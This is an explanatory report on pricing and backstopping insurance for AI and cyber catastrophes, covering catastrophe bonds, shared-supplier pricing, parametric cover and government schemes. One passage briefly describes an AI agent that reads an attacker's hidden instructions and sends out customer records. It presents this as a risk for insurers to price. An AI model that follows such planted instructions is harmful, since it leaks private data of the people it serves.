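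A stricter test is to assume that investors would accept the property bond market's average multiple of 2.97 for cyber risk. The lowest layer of Beazley's latest bond would then be fairly priced if the true hazard were 1.7 times the modelled level, and the top layer if it were 2.9 times. For the two bonds Beazley issued in 2024, the figures are 3.5 and 3.8 times. The comparison is rough because multiples also depend on how rare a loss is, but investors now have much less protection against an error in the model.

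Errors of this size are plausible. Moody's, whose subsidiary RMS modelled Beazley's bond, put the chance of a $24.9 billion market loss at less than a quarter of CyberCube's estimate. If the lowest layer were four times as risky as modelled, its expected loss would be 8.2%, leaving investors 2.3% for bearing the risk. If AI then doubled the hazard, they would lose almost 6% a year on average. Investors in the top layer would still earn slightly more than their expected loss.

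The spread is fixed for three years, so growth in the hazard also matters. If the model was right at the start of 2026 but the hazard then doubled every 12 months, the hazard would average about 3.4 times the modelled level over the bond's life. Each of the three layers' spreads would still exceed that layer's expected losses over the full term. In 2028 alone, however, the hazard would average 5.8 times the modelled level, and the lowest layer's spread would not cover its expected losses.

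The top layers therefore do not look underpriced on the evidence available when Beazley sold them, unless the models were badly wrong. The multiples of 10 or 11 on earlier bonds may even have been too high.

### When attacks multiply but none is huge

According to Artemis' *Archive for July, 2026* (2026), the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should be fairly well protected from the turbulence that more advanced AI models may cause, because the bonds generally pay per event and have high attachment points. Man Group invests in catastrophe bonds, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

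The argument holds for separate attacks, because even ten that cost Beazley $100 million each would not reach a $500 million per-event attachment point. Investors would lose that protection if criminals used one flaw to attack thousands of companies and the contract counted the attacks as a single event. Investors in Chubb's latest bond, the first 144A cyber bond to cover total losses over a year, also lack per-event protection.

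The losses that bondholders avoid still fall on insurers and their reinsurers. Reinsurance of yearly totals is especially sensitive to more frequent attacks. Suppose an insurer expects $500 million in claims a year, with a standard deviation of $100 million, and a reinsurer agrees to pay part of any yearly total above $700 million. If yearly claims follow a normal distribution, the chance that they exceed $700 million is 2.3%. If more frequent attacks raise expected claims to $650 million and the standard deviation stays the same, the chance rises to 31%.

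A 30% rise in expected claims has therefore made a payout about 13 times as likely. By contrast, if catastrophic events became 30% more frequent, the chance of a loss on a per-event bond would rise by only about 30%, for example from 1.5% to just under 2%. The $700 million attachment point is 20 loss-ratio points above the insurer's plan, and CyberCube's model gave a 10% chance of a rise that large after Mythos.

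Reinsurance of yearly totals is thus probably the most underpriced of the three kinds of cover. Its price fell by 32% in January 2026, just before evidence appeared that attacks could become much more frequent. S&P Global Ratings notes that bond investors mostly avoid cover for frequent losses, which may not pay them enough for the risk. Reinsurers may reasonably accept less because they can combine the risk with other business. But the contracts' expected losses are not public, so an outsider cannot calculate the multiples or confirm that the price is too low.

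### Whether AI is becoming more reliable

AI systems may also be getting safer as people use them more. Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven by comparing an index of incidents involving frontier AI with an index of its use, both set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each for OpenAI and Anthropic based on their disclosures of harmful content, banned accounts and similar problems. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the total text that models process, and business spending on model access. Trout and colleagues gave business spending double weight because most of the other measures mainly reflect consumer use.

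| Index | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 3.8 |
| Usage | 1 | 19.3 |
| Incidents relative to usage | 1 | 0.2 |

Incidents relative to usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without each series in turn, then without two at a time, and found a decline in 44 of 45 cases. The exception excluded both the incident database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures, which were missing much of the 2023 data.

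The result therefore does not depend on one data series, but several series may still share the same biases. Companies often keep AI failures private, and journalists may lose interest in incidents as they become common. Both would make AI look safer than it is. But AI companies may also report more problems because they have become better at finding them, and their figures include harms they prevented. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement: OpenAI's reports and moderation actions grew 5.1 times from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times.

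Even if the 80% decline is accurate, insurers may have to pay more claims. They usually charge a customer for a year of cover, not for each use of AI. If claims followed the two indices, an insurer with the same customers would have had almost four times as many AI claims in 2025 as in 2023, because growth in use outweighed the lower rate of incidents.

The index also does not measure how large or how closely linked the losses are. In the earlier portfolio of 1,000 policies with a shared flaw, making the separate losses 80% rarer would reduce the number of losses in an ordinary year from eight to about two, but would reduce the 1-in-200 loss only from about 206 to 201. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their index does not measure the distribution of losses, and they believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

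### Evidence that need not wait for a disaster

Waiting for a catastrophe is a very slow way to test whether insurance against it is priced correctly. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe stayed constant, it would take about 147 years without one for the evidence to favour a chance of 1% over 3% by 20 to 1.

Smaller shared failures can provide evidence much sooner. Suppose a catastrophe model predicts an average of two events a year that each cause claims at 50 or more of an insurer's customers. If the model were right and the events were independent, the chance of six or more in a year would be only 1.7%, so six would be evidence that the model's frequency is too low. To run this test, insurers would need to record which claims had the same cause and share the results. They would also need to record near misses, such as outages that ended just before policies began to pay.

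Modellers cannot tell from a count of small events how often one will grow into a catastrophe. To estimate that, they need the missing data on how customers depend on each provider, including how long they would take to recover. If those data showed that a failure could affect twice as many customers as the model assumed, insurers would have reason to raise their prices before any claim arrived.

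Insurers' own price calculations would show whether a lower premium reflects a lower estimate of the risk or a lower charge for capital, which the premium alone cannot show. They would also show whether two customers with similar claims records pay different prices when only one of them needs a particular AI model to operate. If both pay the same, the insurer probably does not charge for that dependence.

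Bond prices can show whether investors react to new AI capabilities, provided the comparison removes changes that affect all catastrophe bonds. If spreads on property bonds fell by two percentage points after an AI announcement while those on similar cyber bonds fell by one, investors would have become more cautious about cyber risk relative to property risk. But Pain notes that few of these bonds are traded, so quoted prices may be out of date.

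New bonds provide firmer prices. If the lowest layer of Beazley's next bond again paid 10.5%, but its modelled expected loss had risen from 2.05% to 3%, the multiple would fall from 5.1 to 3.5, and investors would be accepting more risk for the same money. If the modelled loss had not changed, the risk might still have risen if the model's frequencies had not been updated since Mythos.

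## Repairs to pricing, contracts and supervision

An insurer with better data on AI failures could still charge every customer the same price, wait a year to change its prices, or sell a policy whose wording nobody can apply. Researchers, insurers and supervisors have proposed repairs for each problem, and most of these repairs cost money.

### Charging for a shared supplier

An insurer can recover the cost of covering a shared failure by charging each customer for its part in the insurer's worst years. The Euler principle, which *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) explains, divides an insurer's capital among its policies according to how much risk each adds to the whole portfolio. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) gives a common version:

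**Tail contribution = a policy's average loss in the years when the whole portfolio's loss exceeds a chosen threshold**

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 800 depend on AI supplier A and 200 on supplier B. Ordinary claims average $10,000 a year per customer. Each supplier also has an independent 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs each of its customers $500,000. Every customer therefore has the same average loss, $15,000 a year.

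The insurer would lose $400 million if A failed, but only $100 million if B failed. A fails in the 1-in-200 year, so the insurer needs about $400 million of capital. At 8%, that capital costs $32 million a year. The insurer can spread this cost evenly across all customers or charge it to the customers who cause it.

| | Same price for everyone | Tail pricing: customer of A | Tail pricing: customer of B |
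|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Capital charge | $32,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Expenses | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Premium | $51,000 | $59,000 | $19,000 |

At the uniform price, B's customers pay $32,000 too much, and a competitor that noticed could take those customers. The insurer would then have only A's customers, who each pay $8,000 too little.

The main objection is that the charge depends on who else the insurer covers. If A's customers all left for a cheaper competitor, the worst years would be those in which B fails, and B's customers would pay $59,000 instead of $19,000, although nothing about them had changed. The insurer could make prices steadier by dividing the capital charge according to losses in the worst 2% of years instead of the worst 1%. But the worst 2% includes nearly all the years in which either supplier fails, so both groups would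 pay $51,000 again.

An insurer could instead limit its total exposure to each supplier. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, calculate the best mix of customers for an invented portfolio of 5,000 small companies and five cloud providers. They assume premiums are proportional to each customer's expected loss, so customers of unreliable providers look the most profitable. Even with a penalty for losses in a widespread failure, the least reliable provider usually receives the largest share of the portfolio. An insurer that rewards underwriters for ordinary profit could easily build up the same concentration without noticing.

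Lopez and Nkameni prefer to manage the totals because they think insurers should not single out or reject individual companies for their choice of supplier. This approach is fairer to customers, but it gives companies no reason to choose a less common supplier.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends adding up the possible losses of companies whose AI agents share one model, with no discount for diversification. Insurers have been slow to adopt methods like these. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) still described the calculation of premiums for systemic cyber risk as a research topic. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) finds a similar problem in studies of power-system insurance, which often use preset loadings that have little connection to the capital correlated losses would require.

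### Test results in place of claims

Because insurers have few AI claims to learn from, Trout and colleagues propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data". Testers would run a customer's own system on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, then attack it to see how much damage a failure could do. If an agent approves 10,000 invoices a year and makes a serious error on one in 1,000, at an average cost of $2,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A customer whose agent made half as many errors would have an expected loss of $10,000 and could pay a lower premium.

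Insurers already give discounts of this kind. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' premiums vary by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

An AI model's failure rate is a poor guide to the cost of its failures. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial workflow. They priced each task from a record of the agent's actions and the value of what it could damage. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 a task. However, the simulation favours their method because it generated the agents' actions and the losses from the same hidden failure rate. Their risk score was much weaker on 5,000 real coding tasks, where it ranked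 a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Scores are also misleading if a model has seen the test before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says most developers do not track or disclose such contamination. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 1,000 test tasks, a rate of 1%, but its model saw 500 of the tasks in training. If all 10 failures were among the other 500, the agent's failure rate on unfamiliar work is 2%. An insurer that based its premiums on the 1% rate would collect only half the expected loss on that work.

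A customer could also switch on strict settings for the test and relax them afterwards. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that even when nobody cheats, a score depends on how the testers set up the evaluation and how much effort they put into getting good answers. An insurer can protect itself by using new, secret tasks and retesting without notice. Xu and colleagues also suggest a contract term that lets the insurer reassess a customer that changes its model. These measures make a policy more expensive, so they suit large customers better than small ones.

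Rare failures are harder to detect, since an agent that completes 300 tasks without a serious error could still have a failure rate of up to 1% (at 95% confidence). Many published tests would not give an insurer even this information. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% scored safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how severe a failure would be.

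Insurers may therefore do better to combine test scores with facts that are easier to check, such as what an agent has permission to do. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three dangerous things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that can do all three could read an attacker's hidden instructions and send out customer records. An insurer could charge more to cover such an agent, whatever its test score.

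### Prices that change during the year

Shorter policies are the simplest way to reduce the delay before prices reflect a new danger, but they help only if insurers also update their estimates. In the earlier example of a hazard that doubles every 12 months, an insurer with current data faces an average hazard 44% above its estimate over an annual policy, but only 9% above it over a three-month one. If the data are already 12 months old, the average hazard over the three-month policy is still about 2.2 times the estimate.

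Shorter policies also cost more to arrange and take away some of the customer's protection. A company that buys annual cover in January is insured until December, even if an alarming new AI model appears in March. With quarterly cover, its insurer could double the price or decline to renew in April, when the company most wants insurance.

Insurers could also keep the annual policy but let the price change under agreed conditions. Trout and colleagues suggest measuring customers' use of AI, much as some motor insurers measure driving. A company whose AI agents were handling three times as many orders by the end of the policy year would pay more, and light users would stop subsidising heavy ones. This would correct for growth in use, which can raise claims even when AI becomes more reliable, but not for attackers becoming more capable.

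An insurer could tie premiums to a published index of the hazard. The $23,000 premium in the first pricing example consisted of $11,000 for expected losses and $12,000 for expenses and capital. The insurer could collect this premium quarterly and multiply only the expected-loss part by the index.

| Quarter | Index | Expected-loss part | Fixed part | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $2,750 | $3,000 | $5,750 |
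| 2 | 120 | $3,300 | $3,000 | $6,300 |
| 3 | 150 | $4,125 | $3,000 | $7,125 |
| 4 | 180 | $4,950 | $3,000 | $7,950 |
| Year | | $15,125 | $12,000 | $27,125 |

If expected losses rise with the index, the extra $4,125 covers the increase. If they stay the same, the customer has paid 18% too much and the insurer's return on capital rises from 8% to about 12%.

The contract could require a refund when claims do not rise, but the refund should cover only $3,750 of the $4,125. That $3,750 was for ordinary claims, and the year's results show fairly well whether those increased. The insurer should keep the other $375, which was for the rare shared flaw, because one quiet year reveals almost nothing about that risk.

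The choice of index would greatly affect the premium. If expected losses for a full year were $11,000, an index that followed the 105% rise in published software flaws in 2026 would add about $11,600 to the premium, while one that followed the 37% rise in exploited flaws would add about $4,100. An index of published flaws would also rise when researchers found bugs before criminals did and fixed them, so customers would pay more as their software became safer. Since insurers would profit from a higher index, someone else would have to calculate it.

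Health insurance offers a partial precedent for tying premiums to AI capabilities. *On the market-consistent valuation of health insurance liabilities* (2026) models policies whose premiums follow an inflation index. But medical inflation raises the cost of claims directly, whereas nobody has yet measured how much insured losses increase as AI capabilities improve.

### Defining one AI event

Policies and reinsurance contracts often apply a deductible, limit or attachment point to each event, so who pays can depend on the definition of an event. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts traditionally ask whether losses occurred close together in time and place. That test is little help when one faulty model affects customers in forty countries over several months.

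Suppose an AI agent places 40 wrong orders that cost its owner $100,000 each, under a policy with a deductible of $250,000 per event. The insurer pays nothing if each order is a separate event, but $3.75 million if all 40 count as one. The definition of an event also matters to reinsurers that pay per event, for example when a faulty update and the provider's botched repair both lead to claims.

Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts should state when a group of losses counts as one, for example whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss. An insurer might define an event as all losses from the same fault in the same version of a named model that begin within 60 days of the first. Someone would still have to prove that the losses shared a fault, and an unnoticed error could keep causing losses after the sixtieth day. Still, a definition lets both sides price the contract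 before a loss instead of arguing afterwards about what counts as one event.

Insurers can also set a sublimit, a lower maximum payment for one kind of loss. If the insurer in the two-supplier example paid each customer at most $100,000 when an AI supplier failed, a failure of A would cost it $80 million instead of $400 million. The tail-based premium for A's customers would fall from $59,000 to $23,000, but each customer would bear $400,000 of its own loss, which could be the loss a small company most needed to insure.

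A sublimit is less drastic than the exclusion Trout and colleagues recommend for now, but both depend on showing that the supplier's model caused the error. To do that, a claims adjuster may have to repeat the customer's requests on the model alone, then check the customer's instructions, added training data and document searches. If the supplier has since withdrawn that version of the model, the test may be impossible. Contracts could require customers to keep detailed records, but these cost money to store and may contain confidential data.

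### Paying on a measured outage

Parametric insurance pays a set amount when a measurement passes a threshold, which avoids much of the argument about what caused a loss. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) examines insurance that pays when at least one of three cloud providers is down for longer than an agreed time. AIG launched a parametric policy for cloud outages with the specialist firm Parametrix in August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). A similar policy could cover outages at AI model providers.

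The payment may not match the loss, a problem known as basis risk. Lopez and Nkameni's model of an outage shows why. A company loses money at the full rate until its backup starts, then at a lower rate until the service returns. After that, its losses decline gradually while it restores data and restarts its systems.

Suppose a policy pays $100,000 for each day of an outage that lasts at least 12 hours. The first two customers below would each lose $100,000 a day without a backup and need two days to recover afterwards. The second has a backup that starts after one day and prevents 60% of its losses.

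| Customer | Outage | Loss | Payment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no backup | 3 days | $400,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| Has a backup | 3 days | $220,000 | $300,000 | +$80,000 |
| Misses a deadline | 10 hours | $150,000 | $0 | −$150,000 |
| Follows bad advice from a faulty update | None | $400,000 | $0 | −$400,000 |

The second customer makes a profit, which at least rewards the company for having a backup. The last customer gets nothing because its AI never stopped working. Parametric cover needs something to measure, such as the length of an outage or, in the cyber simulations of *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023), the amount of data stolen. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much bad advice a model has given.

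*Pricing Temperature-Index Insurance under Long Memory and Stochastic Time Change* (2026) explains that an insurer can estimate the mismatch only with records of the index, the insured exposure and the actual losses for the same events. Few such records exist for AI outages. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) proposes a hybrid in which index payments supplement ordinary insurance but do not apply where the mismatch would be too large. A company might receive an index payment quickly during an outage, then claim the rest of its loss from the ordinary insurance after an investigation.

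Parametric cover makes accumulation easier to count but does not reduce it. If all 800 of A's customers bought the policy above, the insurer would owe $240 million after a three-day outage and have to pay it almost at once. Under an ordinary policy, customers with good backups would claim less.

### Pooling incidents, dependencies and scenarios

A shared failure is hard to recognise in one insurer's claims. If a faulty model harms 60 insured companies, an insurer with 5% of the market will see about three claims and may treat them as unrelated. A shared database would show all 60. Trout and colleagues want each record to include the model, its version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the cause if known.

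Insurers have long been reluctant to share claims data because better data let them choose better customers. Major cyber insurers created a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that sharing should be easier for AI because the data go out of date within months. They add that many records, such as how often a model invents facts, would not help an attacker, and that US antitrust law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data. In anaesthesia, researchers used pooled malpractice claims to develop safer practices, which helped reduce deaths and premiums.

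Voluntary reports would leave out many embarrassing near misses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of some serious incidents, but much of the information will go only to authorities. Compulsory reporting could give insurers better incident data, but Currat and colleagues warn that such data may make cyber insurance less available or more expensive, presumably because insurers would discover that some customers are riskier than they had thought.

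Incident reports describe only past failures, so to estimate future ones, insurers would need a register of which customers depend on which AI suppliers, cloud companies and tools, and whether those customers have a working backup. Model providers and cloud companies already hold much of this information but may not be willing to share it. A complete register would also show criminals which supplier to attack for the greatest effect. A safer version might give each insurer only the totals for its own customers.

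Common scenarios would let insurers compare their results. If one insurer assumes a six-hour outage and another assumes three days, a reinsurer cannot tell which has the greater exposure. Lopez and Nkameni report that the EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, has already named cloud outages as a key scenario for cyber stress tests. But everyone may then prepare for the same scenarios and neglect others.

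### What supervisors did after Mythos

Financial authorities responded within weeks of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement. Currat and colleagues list nine responses in a survey they do not claim is complete.

| Jurisdiction | Response |
|---|---|
| Australia | Warned the industry that such models would make cyberattacks more likely, faster and larger |
| European Union | The central bank asked banks to look for even minor weaknesses and prepare for severe disruption |
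| Germany | Began creating a division for short, targeted inspections, and asked firms to fix flaws faster |
| Hong Kong | Began forming a public-private taskforce and planned a new test of banks' ability to recover |
| Japan | Held a meeting of authorities and financial firms, and asked for faster fixes |
| South Africa | Set expectations for continuous monitoring and for boards and senior managers |
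| Spain | Asked banks to improve quality control of new software and respond faster to flaws |
| United Kingdom | Asked firms to act on governance, software flaws, suppliers and recovery |
| United States | A Federal Reserve governor asked supervisors to follow developments, talk to banks and review their rules |

These responses treat financial companies mainly as possible victims of an attack, which is reasonable because faster software fixes make a bank safer whoever insures it. But none of the nine, as Currat and colleagues summarise them, asks insurers to add up what they would owe if thousands of customers were attacked at once, or to check whether their premiums cover it. An insurer could follow all the advice about its own computers and still be unable to pay its customers' claims.

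### Stress tests for the whole market

An insurer can stress-test itself against an AI failure, but it cannot see whether its reinsurers have also promised to cover other insurers for the same failure. Suppose ten insurers would each lose $400 million if a large model provider failed, and each expects to recover $200 million from the same reinsurer. Each may pass its own test, but together they would claim $2 billion, which the reinsurer might be unable to pay. A supervisor that collected all ten results could identify this risk before the failure.

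A useful test would include at least one outage, such as a three-day failure of the largest model provider, and one hidden error, such as a faulty update that nobody notices for six weeks. Insurers would have to count losses on every kind of policy, including those that don't mention AI, and name the reinsurers they expect to pay. Trout and colleagues want Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and other public bodies to commission such scenarios, and say the House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for something similar.

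Passing the stress test would not show that an insurer charges enough. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, distinguishes two conditions: premiums must exceed expected losses by a safety margin, and premiums and reserves together must cover losses in all but a small, chosen share of periods. A stress test is closer to checking the second condition, so an insurer with large reserves might pass while charging nothing for the risk being tested.

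Supervisors could go further and require capital for a named AI failure even if its probability is below the 1-in-200 cutoff. That would address the risk that insurers ignore losses their owners will never pay. But in the earlier example of a $500 million model failure, the extra capital would cost 20 times as much as the average unpaid claims it prevented. Limiting exposure to any one supplier would cost the insurer less, but would leave some of the supplier's customers without cover.

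### What one insurer can do in a soft market

When capital is plentiful, an insurer that is the only one to adopt a repair may lose customers to its competitors. It should lose fewer if the repair benefits the customers it wants to keep.

| Repair | If one insurer adopts it alone | What would help it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts based on tests and usage | It attracts safer customers but pays for the testing | Standard tests |
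| Tail-based prices | It wins customers of rare suppliers and loses those of common ones | Better data on dependence |
| Indexed premiums | Most customers prefer a fixed price | An independent index and a refund rule |
| Sublimits for supplier failure | Customers can get fuller cover elsewhere | Pressure from reinsurers or a supervisor |
| Parametric outage cover | It can sell this as an addition | Reliable outage measurements |
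| Event definitions | Its policies may not match its reinsurance | Model wording from trade bodies |
| Shared data and registers | Impossible alone | Joint funding and some compulsory reporting |
| Market-wide stress tests | Impossible alone | A supervisor's order |

Some evidence suggests that careful insurers can do well without waiting for others. Trout and colleagues report that in 2020, as ransomware spread, the gap between the average loss ratios of the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They attribute the stronger results to choosing customers better and helping them with security. Luck must explain part of the gap, because ranking insurers by their results puts the lucky ones at the top. Skill at avoiding ransomware losses also may not carry over to a model failure that affects careful and careless customers alike.

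Competition law forbids competing insurers from agreeing to raise prices. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, trade bodies and regulators to organise the shared parts of the repairs. They think the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 would have been smaller if reinsurers had insisted earlier on basic security, such as a second proof of identity at login.

Reinsurers have leverage because cyber insurers depend on them heavily, but they also compete for business. A reinsurer that demanded sublimits for AI suppliers in January 2027 could lose the contract to one that did not. Supervisors do not have this problem within their own markets. The Lloyd's order on silent cyber coverage applied to every insurer in its market, so none could gain customers by keeping its policy wording vague. A similar deadline for clarifying AI coverage would be easier to enforce than a rule about prices, because a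 supervisor can read a policy's wording but cannot observe the true chance of a model failure.

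## Who could carry losses too large for private insurers

Even if insurers could price cover for the largest AI losses correctly, they might not be able to offer it, because they would still need enough money to pay the claims.

### Where private capital runs out

The companies that build the most capable models already struggle to buy enough insurance. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost five times as much. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. A captive helps a developer set money aside, but adds no outside capital unless it buys reinsurance.

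Some losses would be too large for the whole industry to carry. Trout and colleagues treat disasters costing more than $50 billion as all but uninsurable in ordinary private markets. They report that many experts fear AI could enable bioterrorism, and that Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone. That is more than 14 times the $688 billion that Gallagher Re counts as reinsurers' capital, which also has to cover storms and earthquakes.

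An AI catastrophe could also reduce the value of insurers' investments just as claims arrive. If an insurer with $10 billion of capital owns $8 billion of shares, a disaster that brings $4 billion of claims and a 40% fall in those shares would cost it $7.2 billion, leaving $2.8 billion. Hurricanes rarely cause such a fall in share prices, but an AI catastrophe could, because AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release, according to Trout and colleagues.

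The developer might not be able to pay either. Its owners, like an insurer's, can lose no more than they invested, so the threat of lawsuits gives them little reason to worry about harm beyond what the company is worth. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem.

Liability insurance helps victims only if the developer is legally responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that private insurance does not make a developer's fault easier for victims to prove. Trout and colleagues discuss two legal changes that would help. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. Exclusive liability would allow lawsuits against only one designated company, so insurers would know whose conduct to inspect.

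### The nondiversification trap

Insurers sometimes do not offer cover even when they have enough capital between them. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden's *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* models how this can happen when insurers have limited liability and risks have heavy tails, meaning that extreme losses are relatively likely. In the model, each insurer stays out of the market, although together they could share the risks safely.

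In a simplified example, each insurer has $150 million of capital and can cover one catastrophe, which has a 2% chance each year of costing $1 billion. The catastrophes are independent. Insurers that form a pool share all losses equally, and none will accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin.

| Insurers in the pool | Combined capital | Catastrophes it can pay for in a year | Yearly chance of ruin |
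|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | $300 million | 0 | 4% |
| 5 | $750 million | 0 | 9.6% |
| 10 | $1.5 billion | 1 | 1.6% |
| 14 | $2.1 billion | 2 | 0.25% |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 | 0.06% |

A pool of two or five insurers is riskier for its members than working alone, because a catastrophe for any one of them ruins them all. A pool needs at least 14 members to meet the 0.5% standard, so an insurer will join only if it expects at least 13 others to join. If every insurer waits for the others to join first, none of them will sell cover.

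If this is why cover is missing, a government might be able to fix it without contributing public money, for example by requiring all 20 insurers to join on the same day. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible coordinating role for a central agency.

The example assumes the catastrophes are independent, but the largest AI losses may not be. If all 20 insurers covered losses from the same model, one failure could cost them $20 billion, and the pool would have only $3 billion. *Sustaining Capital-Boosted Cyber Reinsurance Markets Using CAT Bonds* (Pal, Nag and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reinsurers raise money for correlated cyber losses from the much larger financial markets. But the market for catastrophe bonds and similar securities is worth only about $100 billion, most of which already covers natural disasters.

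### Four ways to pay

Leung and colleagues conclude that covering failures of a widely used model requires a market structure beyond ordinary liability insurance. The main proposals draw on four structures.

| Structure | Who pays, and when | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by frontier developers | The developers, from money they have paid in and then from extra contributions | The mutual, after assessing each member |
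| Catastrophe bonds sponsored by developers | Investors, from collateral, once a defined event occurs | Investors, perhaps with a surcharge for less safe developers |
| Compulsory layered pool | The responsible developer's insurers, then all developers | Insurers for the first layer, the law for the second |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, once the private layers run out | The government, which may charge nothing |

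A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues think one could suit frontier developers, because members that pay for each other's accidents have a reason to check each other's safety. A mutual could also fund safety research that would benefit every developer but none wants to pay for alone. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) expects insurers of extreme AI risks to act partly as regulators, though not to replace government regulation.

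The model for this idea is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by American nuclear power companies. Trout and colleagues credit it with an important role in the industry's self-regulation. But NEIL mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of replacement electricity, not harm to the public. AI developers also compete more directly than most electricity companies, so they may be less willing to let a jointly owned insurer inspect their work. And a mutual with only five members would spread each loss across few companies.

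### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

The United States created a layered system to pay for nuclear accidents with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to CSIS, private insurers had refused to cover commercial reactors at any price the electricity companies could pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the act encouraged private investment by capping what an operator would owe after an accident.

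Today the owners of each site buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the scheme must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors, so these contributions could provide up to $15 billion, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

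Victims have no guarantee of payment beyond the first two layers. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says only that Congress must decide whether more relief is needed.

The second layer costs operators almost nothing until an accident, and then they pay the same amount for each reactor, safe or unsafe. If an accident used up that layer, a company with one reactor would pay only about 1% of it, even if its own reactor had caused the accident. The other operators would pay the rest, so operators have a strong reason to watch one another.

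The government also used to charge plant operators a fee for its promise to cover losses. Trout explains that the fee was a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could lower it only by designing a less powerful plant. The system has still earned the government modest net revenue, according to Trout and colleagues, and has given private insurers the confidence to take on more of the risk.

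CSIS argues that AI is a poor fit for this system because reactors are few and have one regulator, while AI is used across the economy. This objection is strong against a scheme that covers every business using AI, but weaker for catastrophes that begin at a frontier developer, because a law could identify the few frontier developers as easily as it could identify reactor owners. Someone would still have to decide whether a model had caused the disaster.

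### How terrorism cover disappeared and came back

Before September 2001, many American property policies covered terrorism without charging for it, much as many policies now cover AI. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses from the attacks at about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, out of a total economic loss of about $150 billion. Insurers then raised property premiums by about 5% and began to exclude terrorism. Bank loans often required borrowers to have insurance they could no longer buy, which grounded commercial flights and halted major construction projects.

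Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which created a programme that requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). After an attack, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums. If the losses are large enough, the government pays most of the rest. With a deductible of 20% of premiums and a government share of 80%, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

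The programme made cover available again at a price businesses would pay. But insurers pay no upfront premium for the government's backing. If total insured losses stay below limits set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on later commercial insurance. Customers pay this surcharge whether or not they took precautions, so it does not reward caution. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk because someone else will pay.

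Each year, the Treasury also uses the programme to describe a hypothetical attack and ask insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, a cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in one nuclear scenario exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, and note that the terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability, so a government would need other evidence to decide what to charge for a backstop.

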